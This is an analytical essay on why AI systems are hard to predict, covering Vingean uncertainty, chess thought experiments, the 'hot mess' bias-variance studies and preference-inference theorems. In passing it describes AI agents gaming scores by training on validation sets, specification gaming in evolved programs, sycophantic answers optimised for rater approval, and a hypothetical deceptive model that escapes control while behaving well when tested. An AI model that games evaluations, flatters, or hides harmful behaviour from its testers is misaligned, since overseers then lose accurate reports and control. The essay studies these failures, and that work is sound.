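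A shortcut can also be well optimised for the wrong measure. Every TasteVal task forbade training on the validation set, the examples that researchers hold back to check progress, because doing so can raise the score on those examples more than it improves performance on new ones. This was the most common violation, accounting for a third of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn threw out. They found no violations in the final submissions of the current leading models, which they credit partly to prompts and tasks they designed to discourage cheating.

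More optimisation makes this type of problem worse if the score itself is wrong. Suppose human raters prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one in 55% of the cases where the two conflict. A model perfectly optimised for their approval would give the agreeable answer whenever it expected them to prefer it. Someone who assumed the model always aimed for the truth would predict its answers well on most questions but get them wrong where agreement and accuracy conflict.

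## What makes an agent unpredictable: intelligence, strangeness or chance

Armstrong's third premise is that unfamiliar heuristics make an AI harder to predict than either a human or an idealised agent. An agent can surprise people because it is more capable than they are, because it works in ways they would not think of, or because it acts partly at random. Depending on the cause, people may still be able to predict the result when they can't predict the agent's next action.

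### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

A weak chess player facing a champion can't predict the champion's next move but can be almost certain of losing. Similarly, as a chess program improves, a weak player becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI safety, names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor once told Vinge that no one, including him, could write a story about a person with greatly amplified intelligence.

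The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but can predict, before getting into the car, that they will reach the airport. This forecast depends on believing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

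AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that tiny uncertainties in a chaotic system grow until no agent, however intelligent, can forecast its motion. An AI whose plan depended on such a forecast could fail for reasons unrelated to its cognitive shortcuts.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital uses a thought experiment to show that a forecast of a game's result can contain information that a forecast of the moves lacks. Before each move by Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, a forecaster gives every legal move a probability. Even an ignorant forecaster can avoid overconfidence, for example by giving each of 20 legal moves 5%. An imaginary player called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to the forecaster's probabilities.

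By construction, the forecaster assigns the same probabilities to both players' next moves, but the forecaster should expect very different results. Suppose that in each position the forecaster unknowingly puts 5% of the probability on moves that lose the game. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue has an 87% chance of playing at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Deep Blue can usually see that they lose, and avoids them. The rules of chess determine the consequences of every move, but the forecaster can't work most of them out. The forecaster believes that Deep Blue can work out more of them, and the move probabilities don't include this belief.

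The forecaster should also draw opposite conclusions from the same surprising move, depending on which player makes it. Suppose Deep Blue could sacrifice its queen, and the forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the sacrifice is sound and a 95% chance that it is a blunder. If Deep Blue plays the sacrifice only when it is sound, the forecaster should assign the move a 5% probability. RandomBlue then also plays it 5% of the time, whether or not it is sound. If Deep Blue gives up its queen, the forecaster should conclude that the sacrifice is sound and expect to lose. When RandomBlue makes the same move, there is still a 95% chance that it has blundered, so the forecaster's prospects have improved.

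The size of the gap between the two players depends on who makes the forecasts. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Expected Creative Surprises* used an earlier version of the example, in which a computer drew moves from Yudkowsky's forecasts of Kasparov's moves. A commenter pointed out that a computer drawing from Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves would be an extremely strong player, and one drawing from forecasts made by someone who had solved chess would play perfectly.

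### Chance

An agent acts by chance to the extent that its actions vary when it repeats the same task in the same situation. Language models' answers often vary in this way because software usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones.

Chance can also make single actions unpredictable while the overall result stays predictable. Nobody can predict one toss of a fair coin, but about half of a thousand tosses will land heads. A chess player who picks moves at random is as hard to predict from move to move as a champion, and will almost certainly lose. Kasparov's case is different, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Belief in Intelligence*. Someone who knows the probability of every bounce in a pinball machine can calculate that the ball will reach the bottom, but knowing the probability of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict that he will win.

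### Strangeness without superior ability

An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people can't think of all the strategies it might use. Greater intelligence is the usual explanation, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes another. An agent that searches among options people have difficulty exploring may surprise them even if it is less competent overall.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from programs that copy candidate solutions, change the copies at random and keep those that score best. This kind of search has no foresight. In one experiment from 1994, simulated creatures were scored on their average ground speed over ten seconds. The researcher hoped they would walk or slither, but tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over. Another program had to repair faulty sorting software and was scored on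 whether the software's output was in order. It made the software return an empty list, which passed the test because nothing in the list was out of order.

The researchers in these cases chose the score themselves and could have predicted that it would rise. They didn't foresee how it would rise, so they were wrong about whether a high score would give them what they wanted. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen.

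*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the start-up Andon Labs gave Mona, an agent based on Google's language model Gemini, $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. After about a month, the café had spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up, and sold $5,700 worth of goods.

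Most people who could obtain the permit would also remember buying the gloves, so it was hard to predict Mona's failures from its successes. An Andon Labs staff member suspected that old orders had dropped out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. If so, anyone who knows about the limit can predict that Mona will repeat orders. The agent's behaviour was strange given what observers knew, but an explanation can make similar mistakes less surprising.

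An agent can also seem strange because it knows more than the observer. Arbital gives the example of a person from the 11th century who sees a sketch of an air conditioner. They would understand how running river water over a surface could cool a house, but the sketch would make no sense to them because they don't know the physics behind it. Similarly, people who had to approve the plans of an AI that knows more than they do could read every step and still be unable to tell which plans would succeed.

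### Whether safety depends on actions or outcomes

People don't need to predict every action if they can rely on the result. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "Vingean reflection" for justified trust that an agent will use its intelligence to pursue our goals, even when we don't know exactly what it will do. It describes existing mathematical models of this trust as limited.

Vingean uncertainty is therefore reassuring only when the agent has a good goal. In If Anyone Builds It, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* points out that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal. If that goal is harmful, greater ability makes the harm more certain. If nobody knows the goal, people can predict that the AI will achieve it but not what the outcome will be.

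An agent with a good goal can still pursue it in a harmful way. Yampolskiy notes in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe. The friend who drives to the airport could arrive on time by speeding through a school zone, so a passenger who cares about pedestrians needs to predict something about the driving as well as the arrival.

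Engineers can often manage chance by repeating a task or leaving a margin for error. These methods work poorly when one bad action does permanent damage. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting a company's records each time it acts, it has a 63% chance of deleting them at least once in 10,000 actions.

Strangeness causes more difficulty because both the agent's action and its result may be hard to foresee. Averaging over many decisions doesn't help, since a strange agent may repeat the same mistake every time.

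### Where a differently biased agent fits

The LessWrong post *Vingean Agency* describes a range of cases in which Bob tries to predict Alice. At one end, Alice knows everything Bob knows and more. Bob can then use his own beliefs to predict her, because he has no reason to think she is mistaken about anything. When she turns left in search of cheese, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. At the other end, Alice is so simple that Bob can predict her completely. In between, each knows some things the other doesn't.

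A capable AI with unfamiliar biases is in the middle of this range. Bob can't assume that Alice's left turn leads to cheese, because it might be a mistake he would never make. To predict her, he needs to know where her judgement is better than his and where it is worse.

The queen sacrifice shows how much depends on this. Suppose a third player, a biased chess program, always plays the sacrifice when it is sound but sometimes also plays it when it is a blunder. The forecaster still begins with a 5% chance that it is sound, and Bayes' rule gives the chance after seeing it played:

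| Player | Plays a sound sacrifice | Plays a blundering one | Chance that a sacrifice it plays is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, if it never errs | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Program with a slight bias | 100% | 1% | 84% |
| Program with a moderate bias | 100% | 5% | 51% |
| Program with a severe bias | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| RandomBlue | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A forecaster who doesn't know how strong the bias is can't tell whether the surprising move helps or hurts the program. This uncertainty about the result distinguishes the biased program from both Deep Blue and RandomBlue. The bias might also vary between types of position, as Armstrong feared.

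KataGo is a real example. It usually lost to a weak program trained to exploit its blind spot, though anyone judging by its strength would have expected it to win.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its goals. His proof is a short argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
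2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Making the same decisions makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

Yampolskiy's conclusion covers only exact predictions of an agent's actions. He accepts that people may still predict outcomes or do better than random guessing. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists a later version of the paper whose title refers to predicting "All Actions" of a smarter agent. Someone could predict most of those actions without refuting the proof.

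*Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, a set of lecture slides, examines 32 moves by Vladimir Kramnik in a game from the 2006 world championship match. His opponent's manager had accused him of using a computer. Of the 32 moves, 21 were completely forced. A much weaker player could have predicted many of them, because a player with only one reasonable option will take it whatever their skill.

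In a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the basic strategy can play as well as a more intelligent opponent. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* therefore limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. This exception barely weakens Yampolskiy's proof, because a superintelligence would also act in complicated domains.

Even in an apparently simple game, a program may win in a way that someone with a perfect understanding of the game's strategy would not predict. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition at a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program evolved to make a move extremely far away. Opposing programs tried to expand their record of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

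The proof's weakest step is the inference from making the same decisions to being equally smart. A reader commenting on *Vinge's Principle* points out that a person could, in theory, predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. More realistically, a developer could run a second copy of an AI on the same input and copy its decisions without becoming any smarter. Arbital's claim is only that people can't predict such moves "without machine aid", and the proof needs the same qualification.

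Predicting a decision by running a copy of the agent takes about as much computation as the decision itself, and the developer needs to know the input in advance. A copy could show how Mona would answer a particular email from a supplier. To predict a month of orders, it would also need that month's customers, deliveries and staff messages. If software chooses the agent's words at random, the copy may answer differently from the original.

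Yampolskiy supports the proof with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever produce a given output. Particular programs can still be predictable, such as one that only prints "no". Yampolskiy also reports research by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simulated processes whose details nobody can know without running every step. They found that simpler models could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of them.

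The proof's main limitation for Armstrong's premise is that it concerns superior intelligence, not unfamiliar biases. An idealised agent would be smarter than any person, so the proof implies that people can't predict its actions either. Armstrong's contrast between idealised agents and differently biased ones therefore doesn't hold for individual actions, though it does for outcomes. Someone who knows an idealised agent's goal can expect it to achieve that goal as well as its information allows.

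### When cheap shortcuts are easy to predict

A commenter on *Biased AI heuistics* suggested that a biased agent might be more predictable than an idealised one. An idealised agent's behaviour is too hard to calculate in a complex world, but a heuristic that is easy for the agent to calculate should also be easier for someone else to calculate.

The commenter is right about agents that follow a few known, stable rules, such as the agent that rents servers by speed and reliability. Anyone who knows its rule can predict every choice it makes, including the irrational cycle that loses money, without knowing which server is best for the job. To predict an idealised agent's choice, they would have to work out how much speed and reliability are actually worth.

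The objection is weaker when an AI has learned thousands of rules that nobody has labelled. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models do arithmetic without writing out steps, and found that they use a "bag of heuristics". When Llama3-8B calculates 226 − 68, one unit in its network responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to output a number in that range. Other units respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each makes the correct answer, 158, slightly more likely, and together they usually produce it.

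The researchers studied the 3,200 most important units for each arithmetic operation and matched 91% of them to rules that people can recognise. The rules were simple, but a list of them did not show which sums the model would get wrong. On average, more of the rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right. But the units contributed less to the correct answer on the sums it got wrong, and some units did not activate on sums that fitted their rule. Predicting a particular mistake would require adding up all these small effects, which amounts to running that part of the model.

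Adding rules also multiplies the situations testers would have to check. If 30 rules can each either apply or not, there are more than a billion combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years. Testers can skip many of these if the rules act independently, but they have to know the rules to find that out.

A model can also perform well by relying on a collection of narrow rules. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems it had not seen. When the researchers trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed between sets of data. An observer who assumed the model had learned Newton's law would have correctly anticipated its predictions of orbits but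 not of forces. This was a specialised model, so the result doesn't show that today's general-purpose models treat physics the same way.

Identifying the shortcut a model uses can make its errors predictable. Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. The model declines by default, but signs of a familiar name suppress that default. If the model recognises the name but has no other information about the person, it may invent an answer. Someone who knows this can expect more invented facts about half-familiar names than about unfamiliar ones. Without such a trace, even specialists can guess wrong. The same researchers set out to show that Claude does not plan its rhymes in advance, and found that it does.

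Knowing an agent's heuristics helps predict its choices only while it keeps using them, and an AI might learn new heuristics or modify its own. Developers also replace models often, and biases can differ between models, as they did in Huang's yes/no tests. A forecaster would need to check an old list of heuristics against each new version.

The commenter therefore shows that shortcuts take little computation to run, but not that a person can easily foresee their results. Because the runs take so little computation, developers can test a copy of an AI system many times before they rely on it, but they learn only what it does in the situations they thought to include.

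## How much of AI error is random

Averaging many attempts reduces random errors but not those that repeat. If most AI errors are random, the unfamiliar biases Armstrong describes explain only a small part of why an AI is hard to predict. If most errors repeat, people have to find those biases one by one.

### Bias and variance

*Noise*, the 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, compares two kinds of error to target shooting. One team's shots cluster below and to the left of the bullseye. Another team's shots scatter all around the bullseye without hitting it. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance.

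Bias here means any mistake that recurs across attempts, whatever its cause. The cause could be a shortcut copied from people, a shortcut specific to machines, a missing fact or a wrong goal. This is close to Kelly's broad definition of bias.

If error is the squared distance from the right answer, the two parts add up exactly:

average error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between the single answers and their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

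error-incoherence = variance ÷ average error

It is 0 if a system makes the same mistake every time. It is 1 if the answers scatter around the right one.

### A yes/no question

Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes", and a model answers "yes" with probability p. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the model's average answer is p.

- The model is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a wrong answer is at a squared distance of 1, so the average error is 1 − p.
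- The average answer is 1 − p away from the right one, so the squared bias is (1 − p)².
- The variance of the answers is p(1 − p).

The last two add up to 1 − p, as they should, and dividing the variance by the error leaves p.

| Chance of a right answer (p) | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
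| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |

On a single yes/no question, error-incoherence equals accuracy. A model that is nearly always right scores close to 1, so a high score here is no cause for alarm.

The measure is more informative over a set of questions, where researchers divide the total variance by the total error. Two models could each get 90% of their answers right on 100 questions but make different kinds of errors. If the first is right nine times out of ten on every question, its error-incoherence is 0.9. If the second is always right on 90 questions and always wrong on the other ten, its error-incoherence is 0. Asking the first model each question several times and taking the majority answer would remove most of its mistakes. This wouldn't help with the second model, but a tester could identify the ten questions it gets wrong by going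 through the set once.

### The "hot mess" experiments

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues applied this split to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. They did the work in summer 2025, so the models are well behind today's best. The tests included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs graded by automatic checks, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question.

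For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a measure based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares probabilities on a logarithmic scale. It calculates the "average answer" by multiplying the probabilities from each attempt, whereas squared error adds them. They found the same broad patterns with both measures, but the choice affects how to read the scores.

The clearest result is that, on every type of test, questions that took a model more reasoning or more actions also had higher error-incoherence. Such questions tend to be harder, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question at their median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't prove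 that thinking longer makes a model erratic. A long chain of reasoning may be able to reach more of the available answers than a short one.

Raising the reasoning budget to make models think longer slightly reduced the random share of error for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the extra budget gives a model more chances to catch its own mistakes.

Results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose noisily with size. It also tended to rise with size in Google's Gemma 3 models on the hardest questions, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models on the general-knowledge test. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

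Averaging o4-mini's answers to the science questions in groups reduced variance in inverse proportion to group size and left bias unchanged, as the theory predicts. In the yes/no example with p = 0.9, averaging nine attempts would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01. That equals the squared bias, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Averaging doesn't help with an action that can't be undone, such as a payment an agent has already sent.

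Some of the variance measured in these experiments could come from stable quirks, like the ones Huang found when changing the form of a moral question, rather than from chance. The multiple-choice tests gave the model each question with ten different sets of sample questions, three times per set. If a model responded to one set in the same way every time, the measure would still count the difference between sets as variance.

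### A toy optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether a network learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal consistently. They trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points, and the researchers measured where it ended up.

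Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over a long sequence of steps.

These networks always chose their most probable output, so each would have repeated its path exactly if it started again from the same point. The variance came from differences between starting points. A network that always strayed left from one side of the bowl and right from the other would count as variable here, though someone who had mapped its errors could predict them all.

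### Ranking animals, people and organisations

The idea behind these experiments appeared earlier in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), in which Sohl-Dickstein, who also worked on the 2026 study, proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. The evidence came from a survey of 14 people. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains what the entity does. None of them knew the hypothesis.

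Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the smarter one group considered an entity, the less coherent the other group considered it. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and may have understood the question differently. All had or were working towards a PhD and knew Sohl-Dickstein personally. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests another possible explanation for the result, which is that a crow is as coherent as a sea anemone but people understand fewer of the crow's reasons.

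The survey also measured something different from error-incoherence, since a person with conflicting ambitions may still give the same answer to a chemistry question every time. An agent with low coherence can still be harmful. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If its total ability rose from 10 to 100 while that share fell from 80% to 30%, its effective ability would still rise from 8 to 30.

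### Industrial accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues infer from their experiments that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They accept that an AI could still consistently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained it to pursue, so they recommend relatively more research on such goals and on reward hacking, where a model scores well in a way its developers did not want.

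The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* disputes this inference. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would have very high error-incoherence, but the post questions why that should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. The post also objects that the study's assumptions practically exclude deceptive AI systems, which hide their goals.

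If its second number stands for squared bias, the example almost exactly matches the last row of the yes/no table. The critique is right that the score of 0.999 in that row doesn't show that the model behaves erratically in general, since it errs only once in a thousand attempts. But the researchers were asking what errors look like when they happen, and that question still matters when errors are rare. At one error per thousand attempts, a model that answers a million questions a day makes a thousand mistakes. Whether a second attempt would help depends on whether those mistakes fall on the same few questions or are spread over all of them.

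The objection about deception is broader. Suppose a model answers 999 ordinary questions correctly 99% of the time, but always makes the harmful choice on one more question that offers it a chance to escape control. The ordinary questions contribute 9.99 to the total error, nearly all of it variance, and the last question contributes 1, all of it bias. Error-incoherence for the whole set is 0.90. A reader would conclude from this figure that the model's failures are mostly accidents, though the one that matters happens every time. If the test left that question out, or if the model recognised the test and behaved well, the figure would be 0.99.

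Bias can also reflect a lack of knowledge or ability rather than a model's goals. On a science test, a repeated wrong answer usually means that the model lacks some knowledge. The LessWrong post makes this point about the toy optimiser, where the small networks missed the bottom of the bowl because they were unable to reach it, not because they had a different goal. When bias falls as models grow, the reason may be that larger models know more. High variance, in turn, doesn't rule out a fixed goal, because an agent with one sometimes has good reason to vary its actions, as in rock-paper-scissors against an observant opponent. Another LessWrong post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the variance combines at least three kinds of failure that need different remedies.

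In reply to the critique, one of the researchers said that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The researcher also said that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The group has since revised the paper and its blog post.

The results support a narrower claim than the accident forecast. On tasks with known right answers, these models' errors became less repeatable as the work got longer. This is useful evidence about how an AI will fail at a long job it is trying to do, but much weaker evidence about whether it is trying to do that job.

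### Newer measurements

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the multiple-choice data and found a problem with the KL measure. When each attempt is a single letter, a model's most common answer makes up almost the whole of its "average answer" under this measure. If that answer is correct, practically all of the error counts as variance, however rarely the model gives a different one. With three options and nine attempts, a model that is right eight times has a variance share of 1.000, where squared error would give 0.89. A model that spreads its attempts evenly over all three options scores lower, at 0.940. The problem affects the original study's comparisons by model size, but mostly not its most advanced models, because they gave a probability for each option instead of a single letter.

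Even without that quirk, the share of random errors can rise while a model becomes steadier. Here is an invented case with ten questions and ten attempts at each:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong, in the same way | 5 | 1 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 5 (8 times out of 10) | 9 (9 times out of 10) |
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 60 | 19 |
| Answers that differ from its usual one | 10 | 9 |
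| Error-incoherence, KL measure | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Error-incoherence, squared error | 0.13 | 0.43 |

The larger model changes its answer slightly less often, but its error-incoherence is about three times as high because it makes far fewer repeated mistakes. Graham and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, error-incoherence was higher in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest. But four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three open families.

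Both findings can be true because they measure different things. How often a model changes its answers is useful for predicting its next answer, and the larger models were more predictable by that measure. Error-incoherence is useful for judging whether a model that has already failed will fail the same way again.

Graham and colleagues also tested newer models themselves. They point out that a perfectly consistent agent may vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference between the options. In an earlier experiment that forced models to choose which country's citizens to save, the choices varied, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it in every comparison. So Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether someone who has had four beers should drive home. They asked each model every question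 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once.

On this scale, complete agreement scores 1 and an even split between two such positions scores 2. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, averaged about 1.06. Models that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow bad examples scored far worse. GPT-4.1 described itself consistently in all 20 attempts, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself.

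A smaller test separated chance from the effect of wording. The researchers worded each of 20 factual questions in three ways, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat. Every ordinary model's answers took a single position on at least 17 of the questions. Where answers varied noticeably, most of the variation was between attempts with identical wording, so it was mainly due to chance.

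These questions were short and chosen because a sensible agent should answer them consistently, so they do not test the finding about long tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) offers some support for that finding. Across 11 families of models, agents capable of completing a task sometimes failed because random choices led them away from the sequence of tool use that usually succeeds. They drifted gradually rather than through a single early mistake. But an agent failed some tasks on every run, consistently taking the wrong path, so long tasks evidently produce systematic failures as well as random ones.

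### How random people are

People vary too, and by more than their employers think. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman's account of an experiment at an insurance company. About 50 underwriters, the specialists who set premiums, priced the same realistic cases. For any two underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their prices by the average of the two. For example, prices of $200 and $400 differ by $200, which is about 67% of their $300 average.

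*How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), a review of *Noise*, reports that the median difference between underwriters at an insurance company was 55%, equivalent to one setting a premium of $725 and another $1,275 for the same policy. Claims adjusters at the company differed by 43%. When 828 senior executives were asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

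The underwriters' 55% is not comparable to a language model's error-incoherence. It can be calculated without knowing the right answer, and it compares different people, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared attempts by a single model. *Noise* distinguishes three sources of variation. Some judges are harsher than others on average, some are harsh about particular kinds of case, and the same judge may decide differently from one occasion to another. Only the last, called occasion noise, corresponds to running the same model again.

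Different models would correspond to different underwriters. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark, three models graded the same answers, and their scores differed from one another two to four times as much as a single model's scores differed over ten runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a model grading other models' answers agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different models agreed with each other 76% of the time. Earlier studies of similar tasks found 66% to 81% agreement between people. On this type of work, swapping one model for another changes the verdict about as often as swapping one person for another. A language model that picks its words at random can also produce different outputs from the same input, so it lacks the consistency that led Sibony and Sunstein to call algorithms "noise-free."

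People and models are both less consistent on hard cases. *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) studied diagnosticians who judged the same mammograms or spine images twice, months apart. The diagnosticians were more likely to reverse their own verdict on images that the experts as a group disagreed about. For language models, *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* reports conflicting conclusions in 5 of 27 sets of repeated requests, and four of those five concerned the most complex cases. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* deliberately used cases without a single right answer, and some models changed their advice up to 40% of the time when given the same case five times.

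If human experts disagree about a case, a forecaster can tell before running the model that its answer may change from one attempt to the next. Expert disagreement won't reveal machine-specific mistakes on cases that people find easy, and if the model makes such a mistake every time, neither will running it again.

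## Why past behaviour does not settle what an agent will do next

Rerunning a model shows whether it repeats a mistake but not why, and the reason matters once the situation changes. An agent's decisions depend on its goals, beliefs and how it combines them, but an observer usually sees only the decisions. If unknown biases influence those decisions, very different agents can have the same record of past decisions.

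### Opposite goals behind the same choices

Armstrong returned to the problem of unknown biases three years after his LessWrong post. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into two parts. Its reward function represents its goals by giving every action in every situation a value. Its planner turns those values into behaviour, and contains all its rationality and all its biases:

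behaviour = planner(reward function)

Working out both parts from behaviour alone is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name them.

Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a café and always makes the same three choices. The last three columns give the values that three different agents might place on the options:

| Choice | The agent picks | Rational agent | Agent that always does the opposite of what serves its goals | Agent with no preferences |
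|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canned or fresh tomatoes | Canned | Canned 1, fresh 0 | Canned −1, fresh 0 | Both 0 |
| Cheap or fast delivery | Cheap | Cheap 1, fast 0 | Cheap −1, fast 0 | Both 0 |
| Pay now or later | Later | Later 1, now 0 | Later −1, now 0 | Both 0 |

The rational agent picks the option it values more, the contrary agent picks the one it values less, and the agent with no preferences follows a fixed habit. All three explanations fit every row, and they would still fit however many rows the table had. Mindermann and Armstrong proved more generally that for any behaviour and any goals, some planner produces that behaviour from those goals. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the goals and always produce the observed behaviour.

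An observer can still predict the agent's next tomato order. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the agent does in every situation it covers. The ambiguity matters when the agent's planning changes or when someone acts on the inferred goals. If developers corrected the agent's planning, the rational agent would keep buying canned tomatoes and the contrary one would switch to fresh. A second AI that tried to help the agent would face the same uncertainty. Whatever it did, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some goals consistent with the agent's past behaviour.

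### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every correct explanation has to reproduce the agent's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program that does only that. The three explanations in the table are barely longer than that program. For example, "Value whatever the agent does at 1 and everything else at 0" adds about a line of code.

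A realistic explanation of a person has to contain much more, such as how far an anchor moves that person's estimates and why anchors seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Suppose a program for the behaviour alone takes 10,000 bits, the "values whatever it does" explanation takes 10,020, and the realistic one takes 10,200. A common way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit. The realistic explanation is 180 bits longer than the "values whatever it does" explanation, so it starts at odds of more than 10^54 to 1 against. No further observation can improve those odds, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

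We also can't use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their exact opposite. Given a realistic explanation of the person's behaviour, we can reverse all the goals and have the planner, the part that turns goals into actions, reverse them back. This makes the program only slightly longer.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the realistic explanation must be longer, which Mindermann and Armstrong call a conjecture. Their evidence is that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions, so a realistic explanation has to include choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. An explanation's length also depends on the programming language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation.

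### How people read one another

People work out each other's goals all the time, despite the theorem. When a chess player loses a queen and groans, spectators conclude that the player blundered. The moves alone would also fit a player who wanted to lose, but spectators dismiss that possibility because they assume that chess players usually want to win and that a groan expresses regret.

People's judgements of one another often agree, and Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that people cannot get them from observation alone.

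The same assumptions are less reliable for an AI. A language model that apologises after an error may do so because people apologise in its training text, so its apology is weaker evidence about what it was trying to do than a person's would be. Models inherit some human biases, so some assumptions about people will carry over, but an observer can't tell in advance which assumptions will.

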